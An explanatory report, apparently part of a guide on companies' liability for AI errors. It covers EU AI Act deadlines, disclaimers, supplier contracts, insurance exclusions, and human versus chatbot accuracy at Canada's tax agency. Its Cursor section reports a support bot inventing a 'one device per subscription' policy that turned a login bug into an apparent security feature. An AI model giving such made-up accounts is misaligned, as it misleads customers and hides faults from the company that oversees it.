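| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They were postponed by an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

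Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act's transparency duties were not postponed. People who deal with a chatbot must be able to tell that it is one, unless this is obvious. This rule covers a shop's returns assistant, though the assistant isn't a high-risk system. A model that ranks job applicants generally is, so from December 2027 it will have to meet requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's article on oversight names automation bias and requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of it.

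Another reason is that older laws still apply. The Hamm judges based their ruling on Germany's law against unfair competition and did not need any of the AI Act's postponed duties to reach it.

### The policy that Cursor's support bot invented

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One wrote to customer support and got an email from a bot named "Sam". The email, as quoted by eWeek, said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

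The real cause was a fault in how the program handled logins, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The bot's reply turned a visible failure into a hidden one, because users who keep getting logged out normally report a bug but have no reason to once they are told it is a security feature. Wu's term "fail-plausible" fits this case.

The false policy was discovered because it annoyed people. The user posted the reply online, others took it as confirmation that the rules had changed, and several said they were cancelling. A company representative corrected the error on Reddit about three hours later, according to dev.ua, and one of the founders then apologized. The bot might have repeated a false rule for months if nobody had minded it.

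*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, described "a wave of cancellations", but the evidence is what users posted, and nobody gave a number. Cursor had about US$100 million in annual revenue at the time. Its annualized revenue later reached US$1 billion, according to Fortune, and investors valued it at US$29 billion by December, as *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported. The company might have grown faster without the incident, but a large and lasting loss of customers is hard to reconcile with these figures.

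To measure how many cancellations the false answer caused, Cursor would have had to compare users who received it with similar users who had the same login problem but received a correct answer. Comparing cancellations before and after the incident wouldn't be enough, because some people would have cancelled because of the login problem itself.

Goldman's article also quotes Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a healthcare company and had a different problem with Cursor. Support sent her the same reply several times, which she thought an AI had probably written, and it never solved the problem. "I stopped using it," she said. Her departure would have gone unreported if Goldman hadn't been writing about something else. Many consumers in the Qualtrics survey also left quietly.

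Press attention is therefore a poor guide to lost business. Reporters choose stories with a famous company, a sympathetic customer or an irony, such as an AI company misled by its own AI. The electronics shop has none of these, so no newspaper mentions its wrong answers. Suppose that half of its 500 misinformed customers a month notice the mistake, that one in ten of those never comes back, and that each lost customer would have brought in €80 of profit. The shop then loses €2,000 for every month of wrong answers.

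The shop can replace the guess of one in ten with a measurement. When a random audit finds a wrong answer, the shop can record the customer's number and check six months later whether they have bought anything since. It can then do the same for customers who got correct answers to similar questions. With only a few dozen wrong answers, the comparison will be rough, but it will include customers who never complained.

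### What disclaimers cover

Companies often put a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot. In the Moffatt case, a link to the correct policy didn't protect the airline, and in the Hamm case, the public's general awareness of AI errors didn't protect the clinic. Neither court considered a prominent warning next to the answer. Such a warning might help in a negligence case, where the customer has to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. It would probably help less if the company also presents the chatbot as the place to ask about refunds, because customers could then fairly expect to rely on its answers about them.

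A warning to customers also doesn't protect outsiders, such as the German association that Grok made a false claim about. It may not change behaviour much either. The consultants who knew that GPT-4 could be wrong still accepted its advice on the brand problem.

A more useful notice includes a commitment, such as "If our assistant gives you a later deadline than our policy, we will honour it." This costs the shop money each time the assistant gives a deadline that is too late, but it removes the dispute and gives customers a reason to report the error. It doesn't help in the headphones case, where the deadline the assistant gave was too early. For that kind of mistake, the shop has to find the affected conversations and write to the customers.

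### What supplier contracts cover

A contractor had built the clinic's chatbot, and the judges held that the clinic was also responsible for the contractor's work. A contract with a supplier can't change what a company owes its customers. At best, the company can recover some of the money from the supplier afterwards, if the contract provides for it.

The Australian department was in a better position because it was the buyer and still had leverage. It argued that the final instalment depended on a report of professional quality, so it could demand a specific sum without proving how much harm the errors had done. It also complained that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. A company that buys reports or software can write a contract that makes the final payment depend on a check of the sources and requires the supplier to disclose any use of AI, including for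 formatting.

### What insurance covers

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that one of these clauses, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The last category includes defamation.

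Suppose the shop's AI assistant tells a customer to use the wrong charger, and the battery starts a fire. A general liability policy might normally pay for the damage, but with this exclusion it probably wouldn't. The exclusion wouldn't apply if an employee had given the same advice without using AI.

Most of the losses in this section are purely financial. Neither Moffatt nor Deloitte's client suffered injury or property damage. General liability policies usually don't cover such losses, so a company would need professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in services and advice. A manager who learns that the general policy has no AI exclusion may wrongly conclude that it covers a bad refund answer.

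The new clauses define generative AI broadly. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from Big "I", an association of US insurance agents, the definition covers any "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. That would include a drafting assistant in an email program or an AI customer-service agent, but probably not a chatbot that only selects from fixed replies.

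It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but an insurer that asks may never apply them to a particular customer. Fenwick, a law firm, compares the change with the history of cyber insurance. Older policies didn't mention cyberattacks, so nobody was sure whether attacks were covered. Insurers then wrote exclusions and began to sell separate cyber policies. They seem to be doing the same with AI, and some already offer explicit cover for it. A company should read its own policies before assuming that it is or isn't covered.

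### Human staff also make mistakes

One objection to all these cases is that people give wrong answers too. The Moffatt decision is neatly numbered but contains a wrong total, which is as good an example of a hidden failure as anything a chatbot wrote. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which makes C$1,640.36, but Rivers wrote C$1,630.36 and wrongly corrected Moffatt's subtraction. He also made the reduced price of the first flight C$10 too high. Without these two errors, the damages would have been C$670.88 instead of C$650.88.

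An Air Canada employee also had a chance to prevent the dispute. Moffatt called the airline on the day of the first booking and asked about the discount. The employee quoted about C$380 per flight, and there is no evidence that they mentioned the rule against claiming the discount after travel.

The best figures on human error come from Canada's tax agency. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls to the agency's staff between February and May 2025 and asked general questions about taxes and benefits:

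| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

Staff were accurate much more often when callers asked about their own accounts. The auditors measured this differently, from recordings of real calls, but the contrast suggests that staff were better at reading a record than at remembering general rules. The agency also gave them little reason to concentrate on accuracy. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that accuracy made up less than 9% of the score in their performance evaluations.

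The same audit also tested chatbots. The agency's own, Charlie, answered two of six questions accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). The difference between five out of six and the staff's 17% is not enough by itself to conclude that the agency should replace its staff with a language model.

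Six questions are too few to support that conclusion, because a tool with a 50% chance of getting each question right would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. Charlie's result is even weaker evidence about language models, because Charlie was a rule-based system, not a generative one, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) points out. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, also told a parliamentary committee that Charlie struggled with questions about business taxes because it contained only general information on personal income tax (openparliament.ca).

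A fair comparison would give staff and the AI system the same real requests, in their usual proportions. The tax agency's staff would score poorly on general questions and much better on questions about accounts, so the mix of questions could decide the result. Graders shouldn't know which answers came from the AI, and they should count harmful errors more heavily than harmless ones.

The comparison also has to include people who never got an answer. Of more than 32 million calls to the tax agency in a year, just over 10 million reached an employee, after an average wait of about 31 minutes. Some of the other callers used the automated service, but others presumably gave up. A chatbot that answers at once and is right 80% of the time might serve the public better than an expert most callers can't reach. It might also do more harm, because callers who give up at least know they have no answer.

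The alternatives a company is realistically considering also matter, and they are rarely just a model working alone or a person working alone. A shop might compare employees without AI, employees who edit a model's drafts, and a model that hands difficult cases to employees. Deloitte's errors came from an arrangement like the second, in which a model completed the citations and people reviewed them.

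Employees and a model can have the same error rate but spread their errors differently. If 20 employees each misremember a different rule, a customer who asks twice may get two answers and notice the conflict. If the model has an outdated policy, every customer may get the same wrong deadline, and asking twice won't reveal the error. That one error can cause hundreds of losses in a week. It is also easier to fix because it has a single source. Aesthetify stopped its chatbot's false claims with one instruction and one filter, while the Canadian tax agency would have to retrain about 4,500 people.
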